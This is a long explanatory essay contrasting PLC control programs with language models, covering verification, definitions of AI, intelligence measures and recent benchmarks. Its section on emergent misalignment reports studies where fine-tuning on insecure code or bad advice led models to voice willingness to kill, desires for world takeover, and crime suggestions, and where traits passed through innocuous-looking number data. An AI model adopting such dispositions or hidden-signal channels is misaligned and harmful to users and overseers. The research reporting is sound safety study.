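Larson and Goertzel sort AI systems by capability, but an engineer who is responsible for a machine may care more about where its behaviour came from. A person wrote the rung that fills the tank and can explain every term in it, whereas a language model learns its billions of parameters from data. A hand-typed copy of those parameters would compute the same results. Origin might still matter if people can prove things about written rules that they can't prove about learned behaviour, or if they can change a written rule without affecting anything else.

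### Checking a PLC program

The tank's rung is small enough to check completely:

Pump = (Start OR Pump_previous) AND NOT Stop AND NOT TankFull

Its 16 cases come out as follows.

| TankFull | Stop | Number of cases | Pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 8 | Off in all 8 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | Off in all 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | On in 3, off when Start and Pump_previous are both 0 |

The pump is off in all eight cases where the tank is full. Those cases include both values of Pump_previous, so it doesn't matter what happened earlier. This proves that the pump will be off at the end of every scan in which the float switch reads "full", but it doesn't prove anything about the actual water level. Engineers could have proved that the PLC at Taum Sauk would stop the last pump at a reading of 1,594 feet, and the reservoir would still have overflowed.

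A shorter argument gives the same result. When TankFull is 1, NOT TankFull is 0, so the whole expression is 0 for all eight combinations of the other three variables. Model checkers, programs that search for any way a system could break a requirement, depend on shortcuts like this because most real PLC programs have far too many cases to list.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, developed a model-checking platform for PLCs. Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez (2022), in *PLCverif*, describe how it works:

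1. The tool translates the PLC program into a graph of states and the transitions between them.
2. An engineer states a requirement, either as a formula or by filling the gaps in a standard sentence about what must be true at the end of a scan.
3. The tool removes the parts of the program that can't affect this requirement.
4. It passes the rest to an existing model checker.
5. It reports either that the requirement always holds or that it found a counterexample, which is a set of values that leads to a violation.

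Fernández, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2022), in *Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software*, used PLCverif on the system that keeps people away from the beam of one of CERN's accelerators. One of the system's functions checks whether the doors and emergency handles in an area are in a safe state. Its settings and inputs can combine in about 5 × 10^555 ways. Listing them at a billion a second would take more than 10^539 years. PLCverif proved the requirement for all 16 groups of interlocked devices in 41 seconds.

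In another function, PLCverif found two requirements that the program could violate. One violation came from a mistake in the documentation, where a formula was missing a variable. The other came from a bug in the program's conditions for releasing an access key, which the developers fixed before the system went into service.

Model checking often fails on larger programs. A 16-bit number can have 65,536 values, and a few such numbers can have too many combinations to search. Engineers can split a large project into parts and check each one, but as of 2022, CERN's team had found no general way to combine the results.

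Another limit is that PLCverif's default model checker examines only a fixed number of scans, as Dantas and colleagues, who built a rival tool, point out. If each scan takes 20 milliseconds, 1,000 scans cover 20 seconds, which is too short to reveal a fault in a ten-minute timer. The rival tool uses a method called k-induction. It first shows that a requirement holds for the first k scans, and then that whenever the requirement has held for k scans in a row, it also holds in the next one. Together these results cover every future scan. PLCverif has another method that can do this too, but Dantas and colleagues found theirs 400 to 2,000 times faster on programs with timers. They compared the two on only four programs, each in a safe and an unsafe version.

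Even a complete proof shows only that a program meets its stated requirement, which may itself be wrong, and the checking tool may have bugs. Written rules make such proofs possible, but engineers rarely produce them. In *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service*, Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2025) describe how a team at CERN verified the program that controls access to a particle accelerator at GSI, a German research centre. As far as they know, no organisation had previously trusted another to verify a complete safety-critical PLC project.

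### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network, the usual form of a trained model, is also a formula, so people can try to prove things about it too. Suppose a tiny network reads how full a tank is, as a number x from 0 to 1, and sets the speed of a reversible pump that brings the tank back to half full:

h1 = the larger of 0 and x − 0.5

h2 = the larger of 0 and 0.5 − x

speed = h1 + h2

An engineer wants to prove that the speed never exceeds 0.6. Nobody can try every value of x, so a verifier works with the whole range at once. If x lies between 0 and 1, then h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 0.5, so the speed is at most 1. This bound is too loose to prove the claim, because h1 and h2 can't both be large for the same x. The verifier therefore splits the range in the middle. When x is below 0.5, h1 is 0 and the speed is at most 0.5. When x is above 0.5, h2 is 0 and the speed is also at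 most 0.5. The two halves cover every case, so the speed never exceeds 0.6.

Leading verifiers calculate much tighter bounds than these, but they alternate between bounding and splitting in the same way. Every neuron like h1 or h2 may need a split, so a network with 300 of them could need as many as 2^300 pieces. The same exponential growth limits model checking for PLCs.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of this July's contest, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182. The networks varied greatly in size.

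| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | The drone is stable throughout a given region |
| Sentence classifier | About 4,000 | Rewording a sentence doesn't change its class |
| Collision-avoidance networks for aircraft | About 13,000 each | Ten requirements on their advice about when to turn |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny changes to an image don't change its class |
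| Large image classifier | 138 million | Changes to one pixel, or to many, don't change the class |

Most of the image properties are local. A proof that a classifier gives the same answer for every slightly altered copy of one photograph doesn't cover any other photograph. Classifiers also get more images right than verifiers can guarantee. One classifier, which its developer had trained specially to make proofs easier, got 83.5% of its test images right. With up to 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier could guarantee the right answer under tiny changes for only 66.0%.

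Nobody has proved anything comparable about a large language model. The sentence classifier comes closest, but the competitors only had to verify a small network that reads lists of numbers, which a language model had produced from the sentences. The vision transformers use the same basic design as language models, but they were cut down to two or three layers to make them manageable.

Language models are so hard to check because of their structure, not the number of possible inputs. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^470 possible prompts of 100 tokens, far fewer than the 5 × 10^555 combinations that PLCverif covered in 41 seconds. CERN's function connects its variables through ANDs and ORs, so the checker can rule out vast batches of combinations together. In a language model, almost any parameter can affect almost any output, and nobody knows of shortcuts that work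 as well.

It is also hard to say what the proof should establish. "The pump is off when TankFull is 1" refers to two variables in the program, but "The model never gives harmful advice" refers to none in the model, and people disagree about which advice is harmful. The sentence classifier has a milder version of this problem. Its designers generated rewordings of each sentence and drew a box around the numbers representing them. A verifier can prove that everything in the box gets the same class, but not that the box contains every sentence with the same meaning.

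Some researchers have argued that Rice's theorem makes it impossible to determine whether an intelligent machine is safely contained. Under this result from the 1950s, no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether its results have some interesting property. Fox (2024) disputes the argument in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, finding that the theorem doesn't in general settle such questions.

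Even if Fox is wrong, Rice's theorem doesn't separate learned behaviour from written rules, because it applies to hand-written programs too. CERN proved things about one particular program despite the theorem. A language model that accepts texts up to a fixed length also does only a finite calculation for each token. The obstacle to proving things about such a model therefore seems to be its size and the lack of a precise requirement, and neither makes the difference radical in Adler's sense.

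### What else a change affects

Suppose an engineer adds a second stop button to the pump rung. The change can affect only the value of Pump, the rungs that read Pump, and any later rungs that depend on their results. The engineer can trace these connections through the program and list everything the change could affect. A stairwell light that shares no variables with the pump will work as before.

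Trained models have no such separation, because their tasks share parameters. In the one-parameter model, minutes = w × depth, training on a tank 2 metres deep that took 6 minutes to fill brought w close to 3. Further training on a wider tank of the same depth, which took 10 minutes to fill, moves w towards 5 and makes the prediction for the first tank wrong. A language model has billions of parameters, so it can usually learn a new task without ruining the old ones, but the same parameters produce its computer code, medical advice and answers about politics.

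In 2025 Betley and colleagues showed that a small change in training can have wide effects on a model's behaviour. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, further on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. When they then asked it questions unrelated to programming, some of its answers expressed a willingness to kill people or a desire to take over the world, although the training examples contained no such statements. A model trained in the same way on secure code didn't do this. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

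*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives two rates of misaligned answers for the original experiment. The rate was about 20% on eight questions, but the researchers picked those questions after seeing that the answers were interesting. It was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate of how often the model gave misaligned answers, and it is still remarkable for a model fine-tuned only on bad code.

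Other kinds of bad example have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. They also produced misalignment in another model by using reinforcement learning to reward incorrect answers.

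Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They compared the model's internal activity before and after the bad training and found that some patterns had become stronger, including one typical of text about toxic characters. Strengthening this pattern in the original GPT-4o made its answers misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models improved their answers. This suggests why a narrow lesson has such broad effects. GPT-4o had already learned from ordinary text how unpleasant characters talk, and making it more like such a character is a simple way to fit thousands of bad answers. About 200 good examples were enough to undo the effect of the insecure code.

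Schreiber and Goldstein tested how common the effect is. They trained 12 openly available models on secure and on insecure code, and compared how the two versions of each model completed 240 unfinished sentences. One began, "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The secure version of DeepSeek-V3.1 finished it with "end the friendship", while the insecure version described hunting the person down with a gun. But only two of the 12 models showed the effect in both training runs, and three more showed it in one.

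Both models had over 200 billion parameters. This looks like the sort of size threshold that would make a difference in kind "superficial" in Adler's terms, but other results only partly support it. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fits the pattern, since it found that training on insecure code worsened behaviour in all four model families it tested, including two with more than 200 billion parameters. But *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a model with only 70 billion parameters went from no misaligned answers to about 41% after training on risky financial advice. If there is a threshold, it depends on the training data.

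Schreiber and Goldstein regard emergent misalignment as an avoidable result of training for too long. The models usually learned to write insecure code first and became misaligned later. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, the researchers could have stopped training before it appeared and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. But to find the right moment to stop, developers would have to keep testing the model on subjects unrelated to the task, whereas an engineer who edits a ladder program can find the possible side effects by reading it.

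Developers may get better at predicting side effects. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict which questions it would later answer badly.

However, inspecting the training data may not be enough. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made a model misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666 or 911. The remaining numbers would have looked harmless to a person reading them, but training a model on them could still make it misaligned.

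Ordinary software can have surprising side effects too. If two parts of a program use the same variable, a change to one can break the other. Even a new rung that shares no variables with the rest makes each scan longer, and enough of them will set off the watchdog timer. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes, which Fox mentions as a warning about autonomous systems. Knight's programmers had reused an old switch in their code, and on one server that had missed the update, it turned on a trading function the firm abandoned years earlier. The damage went far beyond what anyone had meant to change, but investigators could trace it to one switch and one server, whereas nobody can point to a faulty line in a model that recommends robbing a bank.

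### Cases that blur the line

Some controllers learn. Suppose a vat stands in a room at 15 °C and needs 30% of its heater's power to stay at 60 °C, so each 1% of power keeps it 1.5 degrees warmer than the room. Limescale then builds up on the heater, and each 1% gives only 1.2 degrees. A controller with fixed settings would need an integral term or an engineer to correct the error. An adaptive controller revises its own estimate of the heater:

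new estimate = old estimate + step size × (measured warming − predicted warming) / power

At 30% power the controller predicts 45 degrees of warming and measures 36. With a step size of 0.5, the estimate falls from 1.5 to 1.35, and the controller raises the power to about 33%. The next correction brings the estimate to 1.275. Further corrections move it towards 1.2, where the controller uses 37.5% power and the vat is back at 60 °C.

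This is learning from data in the same sense as training the one-parameter model, since prediction errors change a number that nobody typed in. But the number has a plain meaning, so an engineer can read it, see that the heater has deteriorated, and keep the controller within a sensible range. Adaptive controllers can still fail badly. In 1967 one contributed to the loss of an X-15 rocket plane because it didn't reduce its own settings as the plane swung violently up and down. The plane broke up, killing its pilot, Michael Adams.

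Small neural networks can also act as controllers, as the drone and aircraft networks in the verification contest do. Their behaviour comes from training, yet people can prove safety-relevant properties of them. In another set of problems from the contest, Ladner and colleagues include networks that certify a control system's safety. A verifier must show that the certificate holds for every state in a bounded range, not just for those near a few examples. Such a proof covers as much as a proof about a ladder program, although it may rely on an approximate model of the machine.

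Hand-written rules can also be hard to understand. The specification for CERN's accelerator-access system contains 106 formulas for 29 program modules, and Fernández and colleagues say that experts sometimes found it very hard to confirm that the formulas described the behaviour they wanted. Manufacturers also sell PLC functions whose code they hide from customers. GSI's program used several of these, so CERN's verifiers had to feed inputs to the hidden functions, record the outputs, and write transparent copies that behaved the same way. The copy of one function, which monitors whether a device has responded, came to about 100 lines. Researchers study trained models in much the same way, except that the manufacturer of a hidden PLC function can always read its rules.

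AI can also write conventional programs. Developers built Vibecheck, the runner-up in this year's verification contest, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Vibecheck settled 3,108 problems, and the organisers marked none of its results as wrong. If a language model wrote the pump rung, checking the same 16 cases would still prove that the pump stops when the tank is full.

Whether people can prove that a program is correct and edit it safely depends on its size, whether they can follow how its parts affect one another, and whether they can state what it should do, not really on who or what produced it. A PLC rung does well on all three and a large language model does badly, but small learned controllers and huge hand-written programs fall in between. Origin is therefore a weak reason to claim a difference in kind. Knowing that a program was trained is still a useful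 warning, because training is the only method people have for producing programs as large and tangled as language models.

### Two official definitions

Regulators have to decide the in-between cases because they must say which systems their rules cover. The European Union's AI Act applies to machines that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Recital 12, an explanatory passage in the Act, excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", so an ordinary PLC program written by a person seems to fall outside the Act.

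In July 2025 the European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*, which are not legally binding. They classify a range of examples, and the classifications don't match the distinction between written rules and learned behaviour.

| Example | Where its behaviour comes from | AI system? |
|---|---|---|
| Database search that filters customers by purchase | Fixed rules that people wrote | No |
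| Early expert system for medical diagnosis | Doctors' knowledge that people encoded by hand | Yes |
| Chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by formula | Rules that people wrote | No |
| Spam filter | Training on labelled emails | Yes |
| Component that speeds up a weather simulation | Machine learning | No |

The Commission counts the expert system as AI because it draws its own conclusions from the knowledge that people gave it. But the chess program also works out consequences that nobody listed in advance, and the Commission lists search methods among the techniques of AI in the same paragraph as expert systems. It is hard to see why the chess program shouldn't count as AI too.

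The Commission excludes the weather component because it only speeds up an established method. The Commission treats such systems as basic data processing and suggests that many years of established use can be a sign that a system belongs in that category.

Adaptive controllers are hard to classify. According to the Commission, a system can be AI whether or not it keeps learning after people start to use it. Adjustments that only improve computational performance may leave a system outside the definition, unlike intelligent changes to how it makes decisions. The vat's controller updates its estimate of the heater and uses that estimate to set the power. A lawyer could call this a change in how the controller decides, or a routine calculation that engineers have used for decades.

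In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (February 2025), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) made three objections to an earlier version of the Commission's guidance. The July text keeps the wording that ICCL quoted. First, the Commission gives logistic regression, a simple statistical method, as an example of an excluded technique, but ICCL argues that the Act covers it when officials use it to decide, for instance, who is eligible for public benefits. Second, ICCL objects that the Commission says some systems can infer and still be basic, although recital 12 lets a system count as more than basic data processing if it enables learning, reasoning or modelling. Third, ICCL says that how long people have used a technique should be irrelevant.

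ICCL is right to criticise the use of age as a test, because the same program could be AI when it was new and ordinary software twenty years later. The Commission also applies the test inconsistently, since it counts medical expert systems as AI even though they date from the 1970s. However, the Commission presents long use as only one indication and warns against applying the definition mechanically.

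By contrast, American and Australian agencies classify ladder logic and some safety instrumented systems as AI without machine learning. In guidance from December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, with partners from several other countries, define AI as a system that uses inputs from machines and people to make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. A rung of ladder logic that starts a pump fits that definition.

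However, they then focus on machine learning, language models and AI agents, because these raise more complex safety and security questions in industrial plants. They say only that operators may also apply the advice to older kinds of automation. So ladder logic gets opposite labels under the two official definitions, but in practice it needs less new attention than a trained model under both.

Both sides agree on how a ladder program works and disagree about the word "AI", so neither label is evidence that a PLC and a language model differ in kind or only in degree. The disagreement between the Commission and ICCL is harder because it concerns how a system affects people. A formula with a few learned numbers is much easier to understand than most PLC programs, but if using it leads to someone being wrongly refused a benefit, that person still needs a way to challenge the decision.

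## Generality, from one task to nearly all

The most obvious difference between a PLC and a language model is how many things each can do. The rung that fills the tank does one job. A language model can explain the rung, translate the explanation into Portuguese and write a poem about the float switch. The model may only have more range than a PLC, or it may have an ability that a PLC lacks.

### One score for every machine

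Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a measure that applies to anything that takes in information and acts on it. They started from experts' informal definitions of intelligence and took the common idea to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is:

Υ(π) = sum over all μ in E of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, meaning the machine whose intelligence someone wants to know.
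- μ is an environment, which sends the agent observations and rewards and responds to its actions. The rewards define the goal.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward has a limit.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so simple environments count for more.
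- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights are necessary because infinitely many environments cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter chose them to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

A toy version with three environments shows how the sum works. The numbers are invented, and real environments would take far more bits to describe.

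| Environment | Bits | Weight | Thermostat's reward | Simple learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a room warm | 3 | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Alternate between two buttons | 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Win at chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.113 | 0.125 | 0.001 |

The thermostat scores higher than the chess program because its one skill is useful in a simpler environment. Legg and Hutter similarly ranked Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a basic learner that only keeps statistics on which actions were rewarded. Even an agent that acts at random scores above zero, since some environments give rewards whatever it does, and the same must be true of a thermostat. AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward, is at the top of the scale, though no computer could run it. A thermostat and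 a superintelligence would both fall on this scale, so by this measure they differ in degree.

The measure has well-known weaknesses. No program can compute K exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to turn the definition into a practical test. K also depends on the programming language. In a language with a one-bit command for chess, the chess program would have the highest score in the table, 0.5. Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple languages to matter little for highly intelligent machines, but they had no elegant way to remove the dependence on language. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to simplicity. Legg and Hutter also weren't sure that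 people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for processing sensory input.

More fundamentally, the measure can't settle the question of kind or degree because any scale that gives everything a number turns every difference into one of degree. In the toy table, the thermostat and the learner have nearly the same total, although only the learner changes what it does after seeing the results.

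### Having a skill and acquiring one

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that skill is the wrong measure of intelligence, because developers can make a system as skilled as they like at any one task by writing in their own knowledge or supplying enough training data. If a person plays chess well, we can infer that they are good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess. We can't make the same inference about a chess program, because its skill may reflect only its programmers' ability to learn.

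Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new situations differ from the old ones. Suppose two controllers start with the same built-in knowledge and learn to hold an unfamiliar vat at 60 °C equally well, one after 10,000 hours of practice and the other after 20. Chollet would call the second far more intelligent, though testing only the finished controllers would show no difference.

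Chollet's framework separates the "intelligent system" from the "skill program" it produces, a fixed copy of what the system has learned about a task. In the tank example, the engineer is the intelligent system and the rung is the skill program. The rung never acquires a skill, so it scores zero on this criterion. He also says that a sorting program proved correct doesn't generalise to new lists, because they involve no uncertainty. Likewise, once an engineer has checked all 16 cases of the rung, no new situations remain for it to generalise to.

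Whether a system can learn looks like a difference in kind, but it doesn't separate controllers from AI. The adaptive controller that revises its estimate of a limescaled heater learns something, even if it is only one number, so it scores slightly above zero. A language model with fixed parameters, by contrast, is itself the product of training that has ended. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) sensibly describes a system that has stopped learning as having "zero current acquisition efficiency, not zero intelligence". Language models can also pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt, which the rung can't do, but they lose what they learned when the conversation ends unless other software saves it.

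Chollet says that general intelligence is a spectrum rather than something a system either has or lacks. His lowest grade is no generalisation, followed by local generalisation, such as recognising cats in new photographs. Broad generalisation covers situations that a system's makers could not have foreseen, such as making coffee in any kitchen, and extreme generalisation covers entirely new kinds of task. So his criterion separates systems that learn from systems that don't, and among those that learn it measures differences in degree.

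### The levels-of-AGI grid

Google DeepMind's five levels of performance, from "emerging" to "superhuman", are the rows of a grid by Meredith Morris and colleagues. Its columns concern generality, which they define as "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold" (quoted in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025)). *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces part of the grid with these examples for the top three levels:

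| Level | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| Expert (at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults) | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| Virtuoso (at least the 99th percentile) | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| Superhuman (better than everyone) | AlphaZero, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Superintelligence, not yet achieved |

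Judged only by its performance at one task, a PLC would belong at the bottom left with AlphaZero, since no person could check a float switch 50 times a second for ten years. Engineers have had superhuman narrow machines for decades, and it would be odd to say that this put them one step from superintelligence.

The grid has only two columns, which makes generality look like a difference in kind. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this and propose five levels of generality instead. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), divides human cognition into separate abilities that an AGI should match, so that researchers can measure progress on each.

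### Language models that write PLC programs

A language model can write a control program for a plant it has never dealt with, but no ordinary PLC program can write a language model, or even another PLC program. The difference is in the programs, not the hardware, because a PLC with enough memory could run the language model.

Two benchmarks from October 2026 test how well language models do this. Both use Structured Text, a standard PLC language that looks more like ordinary computer code than ladder logic does. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 301 written specifications. They ran each program and a hidden reference program on the same inputs, compared the outputs after every scan, and failed the program if any output was wrong. On average, 84.9% of the programs compiled and 74.6% passed. GPT-5.5 did best, with 96.7% compiling and 84.4%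 passing. The eight models did not include this autumn's strongest, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

In one typical failure, a program should have moved four stored bits along by one place. It copied the new bit into the first place, then the first place into the second, and so on, so the new bit filled all four. The instructions were in the wrong order, as with the stairwell light that never turns on. A later reset hid the fault. Chen and colleagues found that checking only the last scan would have missed 98 of the 157 such failures they examined.

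The pass rate fell from 87% for programs of up to 20 lines to 49% for programs of more than 80. That is roughly what we would expect if models got each 20-line block right 87% of the time, since they would then get five blocks in a row right about half the time (0.87^5 ≈ 0.50).

Matching a reference program doesn't show that a machine would work. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connected generated programs to simulated plants, in which grippers take time to close and workpieces can be left behind. GPT-5.5's programs completed 84% of the easy cases but only 25% of the hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment. They also broke a safety rule in 65% of the hard runs that involved positioning machinery and 32% of those that involved moving workpieces. In one type of failure, a program starts closing a gripper, waits for a fixed time and then raises the lift, which goes up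 without the workpiece if the gripper is slow.

Automatic verification had mixed results. An earlier system, LLM4PLC, raised its pass rate from 47% to 72% with compilers, model checkers and further training, according to *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025). But when Kim and colleagues adapted four such systems to use GPT-5.5, they found no consistent improvement. One program passed all its AI-generated checks and then got stuck. Both the program and the checks required a receiver to confirm that it had the workpiece before the gripper let go, but the receiver couldn't confirm this until the gripper had let go. In a test with the older GPT-4o, Chen and colleagues found that another system's built-in verification accepted 75 programs, of which 69 were correct by their benchmark. It did not accept another 69 programs that were also correct.

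Language models can write PLC programs, but not reliably enough for anyone to install them without reading them first. It is less clear whether this ability marks a difference in kind or only a wider range of tasks. Simulink PLC Coder, a conventional program, also produces Structured Text, but an engineer must first draw a diagram that specifies every block and connection. A language model can work from a page of description. Language models therefore look like one more rung on Narayanan and Kapoor's ladder of generality, where each step leaves less for people to specify.

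On the other hand, a system that can write programs from a description can extend its own range. A language model is far too slow to check a float switch every 20 milliseconds, but it can write the rung that does so. Fixed controllers can't write programs at all. The eight models scored between 58% and 84%, with no obvious gap between capable and incapable models. If there is a threshold, all eight are past it, and researchers would have to look for it in smaller models.

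### Whether abilities appear suddenly

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported this sort of threshold. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some tasks, such as problems that need several steps of reasoning, models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then improved sharply. Wei and colleagues did not say that all abilities behave this way, and a passage quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) mentions some that improve smoothly with size and others that get worse.

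Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps may come from the scoring. A test that requires an exact answer gives no credit for nine correct digits out of ten. The same arithmetic applies to the AI agent that has to get all ten steps of a repair right. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the jumps tend to disappear when researchers score the same models by the probability they give to each correct token.

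Researchers were still arguing about emergence in 2025, partly because they used the word to mean two different things. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that some mean a sudden jump in accuracy, while others mean any ability that nobody explicitly trained, which can develop gradually. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in miniature models, so if some jumps are real, they may not require a large model. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), stresses the practical problem that people can't predict an emergent ability by extrapolating from smaller models.

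If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, a quantity grows smoothly beneath the apparent jumps in ability, which counts against a radical difference in kind. Thresholds still matter in practice, since a gripper either holds the workpiece or drops it. But a developer who tracks the smooth measure may see an ability coming that someone counting finished jobs would miss.

### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

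Scores have recently risen fastest on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet co-founded to test his idea of intelligence. The games come without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then win. People who had never seen the games solved all of them.

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize reports results for a Standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, and now also for a harness that uses features of one company's software.

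| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard or official setup | With the company's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The March figure is from ARC Prize's revised paper, dated April. When the benchmark launched, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

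The scoring makes this rise look more sudden than it was, because steady gains in efficiency can produce a sharp jump in score, much as Schaeffer and colleagues would predict. For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the AI needed, then squares the result. An AI that takes five times as many actions as the person scores 4%, one that takes twice as many scores 25%, and one that takes 1.2 times as many scores 69%.

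Scores also depend on the harness. In the official setup, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol finished it once it could keep its reasoning and summarise old material. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted such settings as fair if any customer can use them and nobody developed them for the test. He still ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark, with good reason. Using one of these, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on one they didn't, so the skill had come from the builders.

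Even with these reservations, GPT-6 Astra's result is impressive. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Astra wrote down the rules of each unfamiliar game in its own shorthand and used them to plan. This resembles the world-modelling that LeCun finds missing in language models, though the games are far simpler than a kitchen or a road.

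How far the result extends beyond puzzle games is less clear. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tests based on Chollet's definition may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Companies have also known the format since ARC Prize published it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less on a private set of puzzle games than on ARC-AGI-3. When one of those private games combined rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 did worse than the older model. This suggests that some of the gain on ARC-AGI-3 came from practice on similar games. A similar private test of Astra would therefore be more informative than another point on the public benchmark.

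### Broader indexes and longer tasks

The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks in its Capabilities Index, so the index is a better guide to broad ability than any single test. The best model's score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. The rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was about 16 points a year, close to that trend, so there is no sign of a jump like the one on ARC-AGI-3.

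METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent August to October inside Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on the company's own index of benchmarks, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the faster trend is clear only when unreleased models are included. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to take the conclusion largely on trust.

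METR is better known for its time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR records how long skilled people take on a set of mostly software tasks, tests the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that time horizons rose from about 30 seconds for the first ChatGPT model to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 this February. The 12-hour estimate had an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours because the model could already do some of METR's hardest tasks. In May, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

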